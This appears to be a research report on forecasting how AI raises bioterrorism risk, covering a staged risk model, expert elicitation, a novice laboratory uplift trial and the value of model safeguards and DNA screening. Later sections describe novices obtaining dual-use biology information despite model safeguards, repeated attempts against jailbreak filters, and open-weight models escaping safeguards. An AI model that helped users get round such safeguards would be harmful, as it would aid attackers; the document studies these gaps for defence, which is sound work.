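Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and from 0.15% to 13% with AI. The top of each range is 70 to 85 times the bottom. Many of the uncertain inputs, such as E, are the same in both scenarios, so a world with a high baseline risk would also have a high risk with AI. The overlap between the two ranges therefore does not mean that AI might make no difference.

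### What drives the increase

Changing the inputs a few at a time shows where the eightfold rise in the product comes from.

| Inputs changed from the baseline | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| Willingness to try | 0.23% |
| Skill of science graduates | 0.57% |
| Skill of all three groups | 0.81% |
| Skill of all three groups and willingness to try | 1.4% |

The trial in the Lab Coach threshold would measure only the change in science graduates' skill, which accounts for about a third of the total increase. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that PhDs would become twice as likely to succeed, that people without science degrees would become ten times as likely, and that novices would be twice as willing to try once they knew that AI could help. These assumptions are plausible, but the trial could not confirm them. Three of his eleven reviewers declined to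 assume that novices would be more willing, or doubted that they should, and one called the assumption too speculative.

Willingness matters much more when skill rises too. In Righetti's simulations, the median stayed below 10,000 deaths a year when only science graduates' skill was raised, to 10%, and below 33,000 when only their willingness was raised, to one per million. When both were raised, the median exceeded 100,000.

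The Ops Coach threshold, by contrast, has no visible effect on the numbers. Righetti assumes that AI would help people overcome practical obstacles, but that the additional people who get through the laboratory stage with its help would be less able than those who get through it today. He judges that these two effects roughly cancel, so he leaves O unchanged.

Virus Discovery mainly affects the size of an epidemic. Adding it raises E from 20% to 30% and D from 2.5 million to 10 million deaths. The published chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

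Righetti's conversion of the trial result into L is open to question. He adds the full ten percentage points, which raises L for science graduates from 1% to 11%. But he also estimates that only about 32% of attackers who put in one month of effort would continue for three months, the length of the trial. If the ten points applied only to those who continued, L would rise to only about 4%, and the product with AI would be 0.8% instead of 1.4%. On the other hand, visible progress might persuade more people to continue, and those who worked for a year might gain more than a three-month trial can show.

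### Filling in numbers that nobody has measured

Righetti had good data on the number of people. He started with American degree statistics, which give about 2,600 relevant PhDs a year. He multiplied this by 16 effective year groups, a figure adjusted for older graduates, then by 0.6 to count only those with enough money and by 3.5 to include other countries. The result was roughly 90,000. He checked this against private sources and settled on 150,000. He based his estimate of deaths on the record of natural epidemics.

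Almost no direct data exist on the stages in between, so he compared several indirect methods. One uses a reference class, a kind of event that resembles the one in question and has a known frequency. For practical obstacles, he used a database of attempts by non-state groups and individuals to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in which individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 cases, or 21%. He based a lower limit on plots against American presidents, where 2 of 32 injured their target, and an upper limit on major heists, where 18 of 23 succeeded. These comparisons are loose, but they rule out extreme answers.

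To estimate laboratory skill, Righetti combined interviews, earlier estimates and the survey in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The interviewees disagreed strongly: some thought even a PhD would struggle outside their own speciality, and others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. An earlier study put the success rate of highly skilled individuals at 55% to 75%, while the survey implied about 11% for PhDs. He chose a success rate of 20%.

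Motive was the hardest stage to estimate. Righetti's methods gave these results:

| Method | Attempts per million people a year |
|---|---|
| Past cases in which a science graduate might have tried | about 0.01 |
| Comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents | about 0.1 |
| Number of people with relevant extremist beliefs, times the share who act on such beliefs | at least 0.00002 to 0.01 |
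| Survey answers for science graduates | at most 0.01 to 100 |

He chose 0.03 for science graduates, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. He gave little weight to some of the survey answers because he thought they were unreasonably high and suspected that people had misread the question. He may be right, but his own judgement then determines the result at the stage with the least evidence. Governments may know more, since police do not publicise every plot they stop. Some specialists told him the true number of attempts involving one toxin was more than 30 times the public count.

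E is the hardest for outsiders to check, because Righetti relied heavily on private conversations and withheld the details, which could help an attacker. He multiplies a 40% chance that a suitable known pathogen exists, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it spreads to get 16%, which he rounds to about 20%.

### The reviewers' estimates

In March and April 2025, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Righetti chose experts whose published views differed, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. Reviewers each gave a range for every input, saw the model's resulting estimate, and then gave their own final estimate, which could differ from it. They could revise their answers after reading a summary of everyone's reasoning.

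The reviewers' median for the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% at baseline (90% range 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% with the Lab Coach and Ops Coach abilities (90% range 0.1% to 3.3%). Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. The web page for GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives 0.1% and 0.6% as Righetti's conclusion, but in the full document they are the reviewers' figures.

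This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and may have stayed close to them. Some pairs of reviewers gave ranges for the same input that did not overlap. The six experts, taken separately, also expected AI to matter less than he did. Their median tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%, while his rose sevenfold. They thought about 350,000 people could make a known virus with AI's help, compared with his estimate of 981,000.

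### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Trials with human participants are slow, so some researchers have asked experts to convert the results of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) directly into probabilities. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this on the stage of a cyberattack in which a criminal group creates malicious software and installs it in a large company's systems.

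The experts started from a 25% chance that the group would succeed without AI. They saw five tasks from Cybench, a set of security puzzles, in order of difficulty. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest one its AI model could solve. They had 15 minutes per task to write down an estimate, discuss it and revise it. Their estimates were 30% to 35% for the models of the time, and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else changed, the risk of the whole attack would be 1.2 to 1.4 times the risk without AI for the models of the time, and 1.6 to 2.6 times for the more capable model.

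The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions from the same information. On the fourth task, members of one group settled on 55% to 60%, and members of the other on 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles. Discussion brought estimates closer within each group, with one expert moving from 40% to 55% after hearing the others, but widened the gap between the groups.

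Only five sets of answers were usable, so the numbers mean little. The disagreement is more informative because it was not about how capable the AI was. Murray and colleagues conclude that researchers need tests closer to the real task, and that more puzzles of the same kind would not help.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a later paper from the same group, extends the exercise to every parameter in a risk model. Experts give a best guess and a range for each parameter at five levels of AI capability, then estimate again after discussion. They have much longer than 15 minutes per task, but a model with ten parameters would need 100 judgements from each expert over the two rounds.

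The 22 experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* discussed who could supply so many judgements. Specialists give the most credible answers, but few know both their own field and how AI systems behave in practice. Superforecasters are good at assigning probabilities, but it is unclear whether this skill extends to narrow technical questions, such as how much a given ability helps with one step of an attack. AI models acting as experts can give many estimates at low cost, but they would be estimating the danger of systems much like themselves. More fundamentally, the paper argues that researchers rely on experts partly because existing tests measure the wrong things, so better tests would reduce the need for expert judgement.

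### Staged models and whole-event forecasts

The main advantage of a staged model is that people can dispute individual parts of it. Two forecasters may both put the yearly risk at 0.3%, one because they think many people could carry out an attack but few would, and the other because they think the reverse. They would respond very differently to news that AI had made laboratory work easier, but their overall forecasts would not reveal this. In Righetti's model, the difference would appear in L and R, and anyone who disagrees with his numbers can replace them in an online version.

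His breakdown also shows which uncertainties matter for a given question. E and D are the same with and without the Lab Coach and Ops Coach abilities, so they don't affect how many times higher the risk becomes. Someone who thinks E is 2% instead of 20% should divide both forecasts by ten and still expect AI to multiply the risk by about eight.

Motive does not cancel in this way, because it differs between groups. At baseline, PhDs account for about 70% of expected attacks, and AI helps them least. AI would multiply the risk by 18 if PhDs were no more willing to attack than science graduates, but by less than three if they were ten times as willing as Righetti assumes. Both levels of willingness are at the edges of his range.

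Staged models are also prone to the multiple-stage fallacy, which Righetti warned his reviewers about. People who divide an event into many steps tend to give each step too low a probability, because they forget that anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. If an event has five steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the overall chance is 33%. A forecaster who gives each step 60% would estimate 8%.

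Errors in the same direction also build up. If all six of Righetti's inputs were 50% too high, his estimate of expected deaths would be about 11 times too high. Independent errors would partly offset one another, but errors about AI are unlikely to be independent, because an AI model that is good at one part of a task tends to be good at others. A modeller could estimate these correlations too, but six parameters have 15 pairs and ten have 45, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that most current risk models assume the parameters are independent. Righetti uses judgement to adjust for the link between skill and practical success. Five of his reviewers doubted that O was a useful quantity to estimate, and one said that skill and practical success were too intertwined to separate.

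Adding stages to a model does not necessarily improve it. The workshop's participants worried that a detailed model built on poor data gives a false sense of accuracy, and many preferred to compare several simple models. A decision-maker can still use models that give different risk estimates if the same safeguard reduces risk most in each of them.

The most serious limitation is that a staged model covers only the paths its author thought of. A whole-event forecast includes every path, at least in principle, because the question is only whether the epidemic happens. Righetti describes his result as closer to a lower limit for the total biological risk from AI, and the workshop's participants said the same of many current risk models. A lower limit can justify adding a safeguard but cannot show that an AI model is safe enough to release.

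Righetti compared his results with whole-event forecasts from the 2025 survey. Participants had put the baseline at 0.3%, twice his 0.15%, and the scenario closest to his Lab Coach and Ops Coach at about 2%, again twice his figure. He suggests that laboratory accidents, which he leaves out, explain part of the gap at baseline. His lower death threshold, however, should raise his estimates relative to theirs. The two sets of forecasts are not fully independent, since participants' answers informed several of his inputs, although he did not know their overall forecasts when he made his own.

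A year without an epidemic provides little evidence about whether a forecast of the whole event is accurate, but researchers can test some parts of a staged model much sooner. L is the best candidate for early testing because uplift studies can measure something close to it.

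## How forecasts compared with later results

Forecasts of an epidemic in 2028 cannot be scored yet, but results are available for two related predictions. AI matched top virologists on an exam years earlier than forecasters expected, but it helped beginners in a laboratory much less than they expected.

### The virology exam

Participants in the 2025 study estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. Their median answer was after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, and most of the experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio to compare existing models with the teams, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, only months after the participants had answered. A developer that had planned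 its safeguards around the median date would have been at least five years late.

A median after 2030 allows some chance of an earlier arrival, so the miss could have been bad luck. But anyone who accepted the study's own risk figures gave AI at most a 20% chance of matching the top team by early 2026. A 20% forecast of something that then happens has a Brier score of 0.64, which is worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

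It is still a single event. The institute thinks models had probably also reached another capability in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. But the same general progress in AI presumably produced both results, so they are hardly two independent forecasting misses.

Participants also couldn't look up how existing models scored, because the exam was not yet public. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, already matched the median virologist. AI went from that level to the level of a top team in about eleven months. A person needs years to improve that much, and forecasters may have expected AI to need years too.

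Models have since widened their lead over individual experts. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that the newest models of spring 2026 scored 55% to 61% on the VCT, compared with an average of 22% for experts. More recent progress on biology exams looks slower. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) found that OpenAI's latest flagship model was highly capable across its tests, but that changes from earlier models were mixed, with no clear jump.

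### A laboratory trial with beginners

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested whether this exam ability reaches people who have never worked in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks of summer 2025 on tasks that resemble the work of making a virus. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

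Participants could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a list of objectives but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them. Active Site's preregistered main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

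Before the results were in, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict that share for each group. The table gives the median predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The 30 biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups in accuracy. The people who knew the work best made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. It wouldn't be safe to conclude much from this ranking, though.

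 The groups were small, and none of the differences that the institute tested was statistically significant.

The virologists misjudged the difficulty of the work more than the effect of the models, since they expected almost a third of beginners to succeed without any AI. Their median forecasts with and without AI imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, compared with the superforecasters' 2.0.

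### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without, so the trial's estimate of the ratio between the groups' success rates is very imprecise. The estimate is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the low end, AI would cut a beginner's chance of success by three-quarters, and at the high end, it would multiply that chance by more than two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

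The forecasters' ratio of 2.3 lies inside that interval, so the trial is consistent with their view of how much AI multiplies success. However, their forecasts of how many AI users would succeed were too high. Four of the 77 succeeded, so the true rate is unlikely to be above about 13%, far below the panel's 27% and a little below the superforecasters' 16%. The panel's 12% for the internet group is still compatible with the result.

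The trial also provides evidence against a large absolute benefit from AI. An approximate 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 10 percentage points in favour of the internet to 7 points in favour of AI. Righetti, a senior author on the trial, had defined his AI Lab Coach threshold as a rise of ten points, so mid-2025 models probably fell short of it. The comparison is inexact because his threshold assumes a longer trial with science graduates.

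Smaller effects could easily have gone undetected. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. They had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which were even more optimistic than the forecasters' predictions.

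The individual tasks give more data, since many more people completed at least one of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists the success rates:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
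| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

AI users did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of AI users and 62.5% of the internet group completed this task, a statistically significant difference. But that comparison excludes people who dropped out, and it is one of several the researchers made.

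Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more AI users than internet users completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report. A modest benefit is still the most plausible reading of the data.

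Success rates in the trial could overstate what beginners would manage elsewhere, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. The trial could also understate what AI offers to people who have more than eight weeks or are better at using it. The trial did not test trained biologists.

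### Why exam results did not carry over

Models of the same generation helped novices substantially with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%.

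On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, took the written tests, and each alternated between the two conditions. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did the coding and design problems. The samples are small, but the effect on the VCT is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

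Beginners with AI were about five times as accurate on a virology exam as those without it, but the best estimate of the improvement in the laboratory is less than 50%. The choice of models cannot explain much of this gap, because both studies included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The participants also differed, but those in Active Site's laboratory study had more scientific education.

Zhang and colleagues found one exception, a long virology design problem on which novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. All participants working on it had received the paper that contained the key method. The researchers suggest that this left AI with less to contribute, since much of its help to novices is in finding the right source. An omission in the participants' instructions and some model refusals make this result less reliable than the others.

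Models working alone also often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were not using the tools as well as they could have. AI users in the laboratory trial seem to have had the same problem. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what went wrong with an experiment. People who used AI more were no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to think AI was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

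*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) found that, as well as lacking hands-on skill, novices had received a lot of bad advice from the models. The paper draws on conversations and notebooks from the DNA assembly task, which includes planning that can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having requested the right materials, but the new one found that only 29 had a workable plan in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

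According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. By a rough calculation, if all 60 AI users who requested materials had had a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 32% of the AI group would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who found a good plan despite bad advice were probably more capable than the rest. Better planning would also help little with the other two core tasks.

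A new trial would be the best way to find out, but trials are slow. Righetti, writing for METR (2026) about the lessons from this trial, says it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while participants were in the laboratory. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what results from the quicker exams mean in practice.

After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted what a repeat of the study would find. Their median forecast was that 7% of AI users would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. Chance alone could easily put the result of a repeat outside that range, and the models' advice has improved, which is a reason to expect a higher result. The panel may have shifted its forecasts too far towards a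 single noisy result.

### How the risk forecasts moved

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median started lower, at 0.18%, and fell to 0.10%.

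Parry and colleagues report that forecasters lowered their estimates of what novices can do by much more than their estimates of risk. This is reasonable because novices account for only part of the risk, which also includes accidents and attacks by trained people, and because models in 2028 will be far more capable than those in the trial. Forecasters may also have lowered their estimates partly because they saw one another's forecasts.

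The institute also asked what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial in 2026 produced various results:

| Share of AI users who complete the core tasks | Median forecast of outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In the middle row, only 5% of the internet group succeed, so AI makes beginners five times as likely to complete the tasks, and the forecast risk slightly more than doubles. When success rises tenfold, from 5% to 50%, the forecast risk rises about fourfold.

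Righetti's staged model gives a similar relationship. In it, an elevenfold rise in science graduates' skill, with nothing else changed, multiplies the yearly chance of an epidemic by 3.4. His scenario is narrower, so the agreement may be partly coincidence, but both methods suggest that risk rises more slowly than beginners' skill.

### Why the baseline was still 0.3%

The panel's starting figure is harder to explain than its later fall. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk in 2028 at 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team by early 2026. AI had done so by the time Parry and colleagues ran their first survey, yet their panel put the 2028 risk at 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel's baseline.

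A change in the question cannot explain this, because the later survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage, and that broader definition should have produced a higher figure.

Bad luck in the choice of forecasters is not a good explanation either. About three-quarters of the later panel answered 1% or less. If the typical person in the population they came from had believed 1.5%, about half the answers should have been at least that high, and a sample of 77 would almost never be so lopsided by chance. The institute could still have recruited from a less worried population the second time. The two panels' other answers make that less likely:

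| Median forecast of risk in 2028 | 2025 experts | Later panel |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team on the VCT | 1.5% | already true |
| Half of novices succeed in the laboratory | 1.25% | 1.3% |

The panels agree almost exactly on how alarming it would be if half of novices succeeded in the laboratory. The earlier question was about making a particular living virus and the later one about the trial's three core tasks, but most of the later panel thought that success at one would go with success at the other. The panels disagree about the VCT exam. The 2025 experts treated a top score as at least as alarming as half of novices being able to make a virus. The later panel, which knew or could have known that models had reached that score, considered the score less alarming than that level of novice success.

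This suggests the exam is a weaker signal than the 2025 experts assumed, and the trial supports the later panel's view. But the trial's results can't explain why the panel held that view, because it gave the 0.3% figure before seeing them, when it still expected AI to more than double beginners' success rate.

The forecasters' expectations also fit poorly with their conditional forecasts. The median forecaster predicted that 27% of AI users would succeed in 2025, and put the risk at 0.3%. When asked to imagine that 25% would succeed in 2026, the panel put the risk at 0.7%. The imagined result had a wider gap between the two groups, which may explain some of the increase. The medians can also come from different people, so they can conflict even if each forecaster is consistent. Even so, people seem to give higher risk estimates when asked to imagine an alarming result than when they already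 expect a similar one.

The same habit could have inflated the 1.5%. The median forecasts for several very different scenarios in the 2025 study were close to that figure. A forecaster asked to imagine a dangerous new ability may feel that the forecast should rise, without working out by how much.

The two forecasts could also differ without either being mistaken, because a conditional forecast averages over all the ways in which the condition could come true. In some of them, a model that matches top virologists can also guide a beginner through laboratory work, and nobody has prepared for it. By the second half of 2025, forecasters could see that models had reached the exam score, that there was no public evidence that beginners could do much with their help, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards. The 1.5% would have been the right forecast for someone who learned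 only that AI had matched the virologists, but the later panel knew much more.

The available surveys can't separate these last explanations, because they do not follow the same people from before the exam result to after it. The obvious test is to ask the 68 participants in the 2025 study for their baseline again. If it is still close to 0.3%, their conditional forecast of 1.5% was a poor guide to how they would react when the condition came true. In its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio, which helped create the exam, says it still wants to better understand how advances in AI translate into actual risk.

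## Forecasting what safeguards achieve

Forecasters can estimate a safeguard's effect before any attack tests it. They estimate the risk if AI gains some dangerous ability, then estimate it again with the safeguard also in place.

### The 2025 estimates

Participants in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* considered two scenarios, one in which AI had enabled 10% of non-experts to make a particular living virus and one in which it had enabled 50%. They then revised their forecasts for 2028 on the assumption that governments and companies had taken measures of two kinds:

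- **Model safeguards.** Developers must keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests that it has been trained to refuse.
- **DNA screening.** Major economies require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar molecules to check both the orders and the customers.

In the 50% scenario, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% without these measures and 0.4% with both. The baseline was 0.3%, so the calculation is:

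added risk = 1.25% − 0.3% = 0.95 percentage points

risk removed = 1.25% − 0.4% = 0.85 percentage points

share of the added risk removed = 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or about 89%

In the 10% scenario, too, the two measures together brought the forecast close to the baseline.

The 89% reduction applies only to the risk that the new ability adds. Total risk falls by 68%. The 89% figure is also sensitive to small errors because it depends on the narrow gap between 0.3% and 0.4%. If each of those figures could be off by 0.05 percentage points, the reduction could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

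The calculation also treats the whole reduction as a reduction in AI risk, although DNA screening would hinder attackers who never use AI. If screening prevented a third of the 0.3% baseline risk, the measures would remove 79% of the added risk, and the rest of the reduction would come from the baseline.

The 1.25% figure already includes the effect of some safeguards. TIME reported that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, when leading developers already trained their models to refuse dangerous requests. Participants presumably expected some protection to exist in 2028, whatever the question told them to assume. The 0.85 points are therefore the expected benefit of stronger and more certain safeguards, and the benefit over having none would be larger.

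### Whether the two measures overlap

The combined figure of 0.4% does not reveal how much either measure would achieve alone. If the two are equally effective, the answer depends on whether they stop the same attackers:

| How the measures combine | Added risk that each removes alone | Yearly risk with only one |
|---|---|---|
| They stop entirely different attackers | 45% | 0.83% |
| Each stops the same share, whether or not the other is in place | 68% | 0.61% |
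| They stop exactly the same attackers | 89% | 0.40% |

A decision-maker can add the two benefits only in the top row. In the middle row, each measure alone would remove 0.64 points, and adding them would give a total of 1.28 points, more than the 0.95 points that AI added. In the bottom row, the second measure achieves nothing unless the first one fails.

Model safeguards and screening of DNA orders probably overlap in the attacks they prevent, because an attacker needs both knowledge and materials. If safeguards deny a novice useful advice and screening denies them the DNA, either measure alone would have stopped them. A trained biologist may not need the advice, so model safeguards would make little difference, but screening could still block the order, which is one reason to expect more from screening. An expert quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* similarly suggests that the most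 effective solution may be to control access to materials, by checking customers and sequences, rather than to regulate AI.

### What the forecasters had to assume

The 0.4% figure assumes protection against jailbreaking, a legal duty to screen, and closed weights for frontier models. Summaries of the figure usually omit the closed-weights condition, as do the institute's own key findings. It is the hardest condition to meet because it would have to apply in every country with a leading developer.

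Participants also had to judge how well the measures would work. In the question's scenario, developers had adopted protections against jailbreaking, but a forecaster could imagine protections that almost never fail or ones that a patient user could get past in an afternoon. A median reduction of nearly 90% makes sense only if most experts imagined protections that rarely fail.

The circumstances that lead to a safeguard can also distort the forecast. Governments might agree to ban open-weight frontier models only after a serious incident, in which case the ban would be a sign of danger. They might also agree because they were cooperating unusually well, in which case other policies would probably be better too. Either way, part of the difference between the forecasts with and without the ban would come from these circumstances rather than from the ban itself.

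### DNA screening in 2026

When the study came out in July 2025, American companies had no legal duty to screen the sequences they received, according to TIME. Specialists were still asking for one a year later. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites a 2026 open letter in support of compulsory screening and record-keeping. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends that the United States extend screening to all private-sector orders above a short minimum length, verify customers and make companies report failed checks.

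Voluntary screening has performed badly in at least one test. According to slides presented to a California State Assembly committee in 2025, 36 of 38 DNA providers filled a test order. That result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that screening already stops most attackers. However, one test can't show how companies would respond to every suspicious order, and a legal duty would give them a stronger reason to be careful.

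The share of companies that screen does not reliably indicate the share of attackers that screening would stop. If nine in ten companies screened perfectly, an attacker who chose one at random would fail nine times out of ten, but an attacker who knew which company did not screen could order from it unhindered. The survey's assumption of a legal requirement in all major economies matters a great deal, because a requirement in one country would remove much less than a proportional share of the risk.

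Even universal screening has technical limits. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* explains that companies have usually compared orders with lists of known dangerous pathogens, which works less well for threats that are not listed. The checks also produce many false alarms, which people must review at considerable cost. Machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory could also reduce how many orders go through companies.

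### Jailbreaks and downloadable models

The evidence on model safeguards is mixed but mostly discouraging. Zhang and colleagues, in the study of novices doing biology tasks on a computer, found that most participants had little difficulty getting dual-use information (useful for both good and harm) despite the models' safeguards. However, the tasks came from benchmarks, and a filter that allows a benchmark question might still block an openly malicious request. *how to solve ai biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a *New York Times* investigation that collected transcripts of publicly available models giving dangerous help. These transcripts show that safeguards can fail, but not how often they do or whether the person asking could have used the answer.

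In 2026, OpenAI offered a "bio bug bounty" for its GPT-5.5 model, paying outsiders to find weaknesses in its biological safeguards so that the company could fix them before someone exploited them. Such a bounty improves safeguards over time, but offering one suggests that the company isn't sure it has found every weakness.

A filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests may stop more or less than 99% of attackers. If each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, though an attack would require many. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can suspend an account after the first few, so monitoring users may matter as much as the filter's success rate.

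None of this applies to an open-weight model, because the user controls the copy. The Frontier Model Forum's list of model-level safeguards covers only misuse of systems that people have accessed legitimately, and many of these safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. The developer also cannot fix a copy that someone has already downloaded.

Capable open-weight models are already available. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 76.9% on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, compared with 79.0% for human experts. As the laboratory trial showed, a score like this does not mean that the model can make a beginner competent. But a closed-weights rule for future frontier models would leave DeepSeek-R1 in circulation, along with every other open-weight model released before the rule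 took effect.

This is a serious problem for the 0.4% forecast because the survey placed the dangerous ability in early 2026 and the epidemic in 2028. If open-weight models were less than 21 months behind the leading closed ones, people could download a model with the same ability before 2028 began. Without the closed-weights condition, protection against jailbreaking would by then stop only attackers who kept using a protected model.

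### How the gaps change the estimate

A rough calculation can show how much these gaps matter. It starts from the middle row of the earlier table, where each measure at full strength removes 68% of the added risk, whether or not the other is in place. At half strength, each removes 34%. Nobody has measured these shares, which are illustrative values chosen to reproduce the experts' combined forecast of 0.4%.

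| Model safeguards | DNA screening | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength | Full strength | 0.40% |
| Half strength | Full strength | 0.50% |
| None | Full strength | 0.61% |
| Half strength | Half strength | 0.72% |
| None | Half strength | 0.93% |
| None | None | 1.25% |

If open-weight models let half the attackers avoid model safeguards, the risk rises from 0.40% to 0.50%. If screening is also half as effective as the experts imagined, the risk is 0.72%, and the measures remove 56% of the added risk instead of 89%. If model safeguards have no effect and screening is half as effective, the measures remove a third of the added risk.

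The table also shows that each measure achieves less when the other works well. Full-strength screening saves 0.21 points when model safeguards work fully and 0.64 points when they don't work at all. Open-weight models therefore strengthen the case for screening, since someone using an unprotected model still has to obtain the materials. The numbers depend on the assumptions, but the pattern holds whenever the two measures would stop some of the same people.

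Today's models probably do not create the danger in the survey's scenario, so the current gaps in safeguards matter less. Only 5% of AI users completed the core tasks in the laboratory trial, far below the 50% that the survey's participants imagined. When Parry and colleagues later asked about success rates closer to the trial's, the median forecast of risk was 0.3% if 5% of AI users succeeded and 0.7% if 25% did. If the two measures removed 89% of the difference between those forecasts, they would lower the risk by about 0.36 percentage points, less than half of the 0.85 points in the original scenario. Weak safeguards matter more as models become more useful to beginners, and a law that takes years to pass has to be ready for those later models.

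### Layers of defence

Many biosecurity specialists favour layers of protection over any single measure. RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (2026) proposes nine mitigations meant to detect, disrupt or deter an attacker at different points. Steph Guerra, its lead author, argues that "no single intervention is going to be bulletproof", because an attacker could get round any one layer. A January 2026 report from FAS, a policy organisation that works on global risks, also favours a layered approach that includes model safeguards and synthesis screening.

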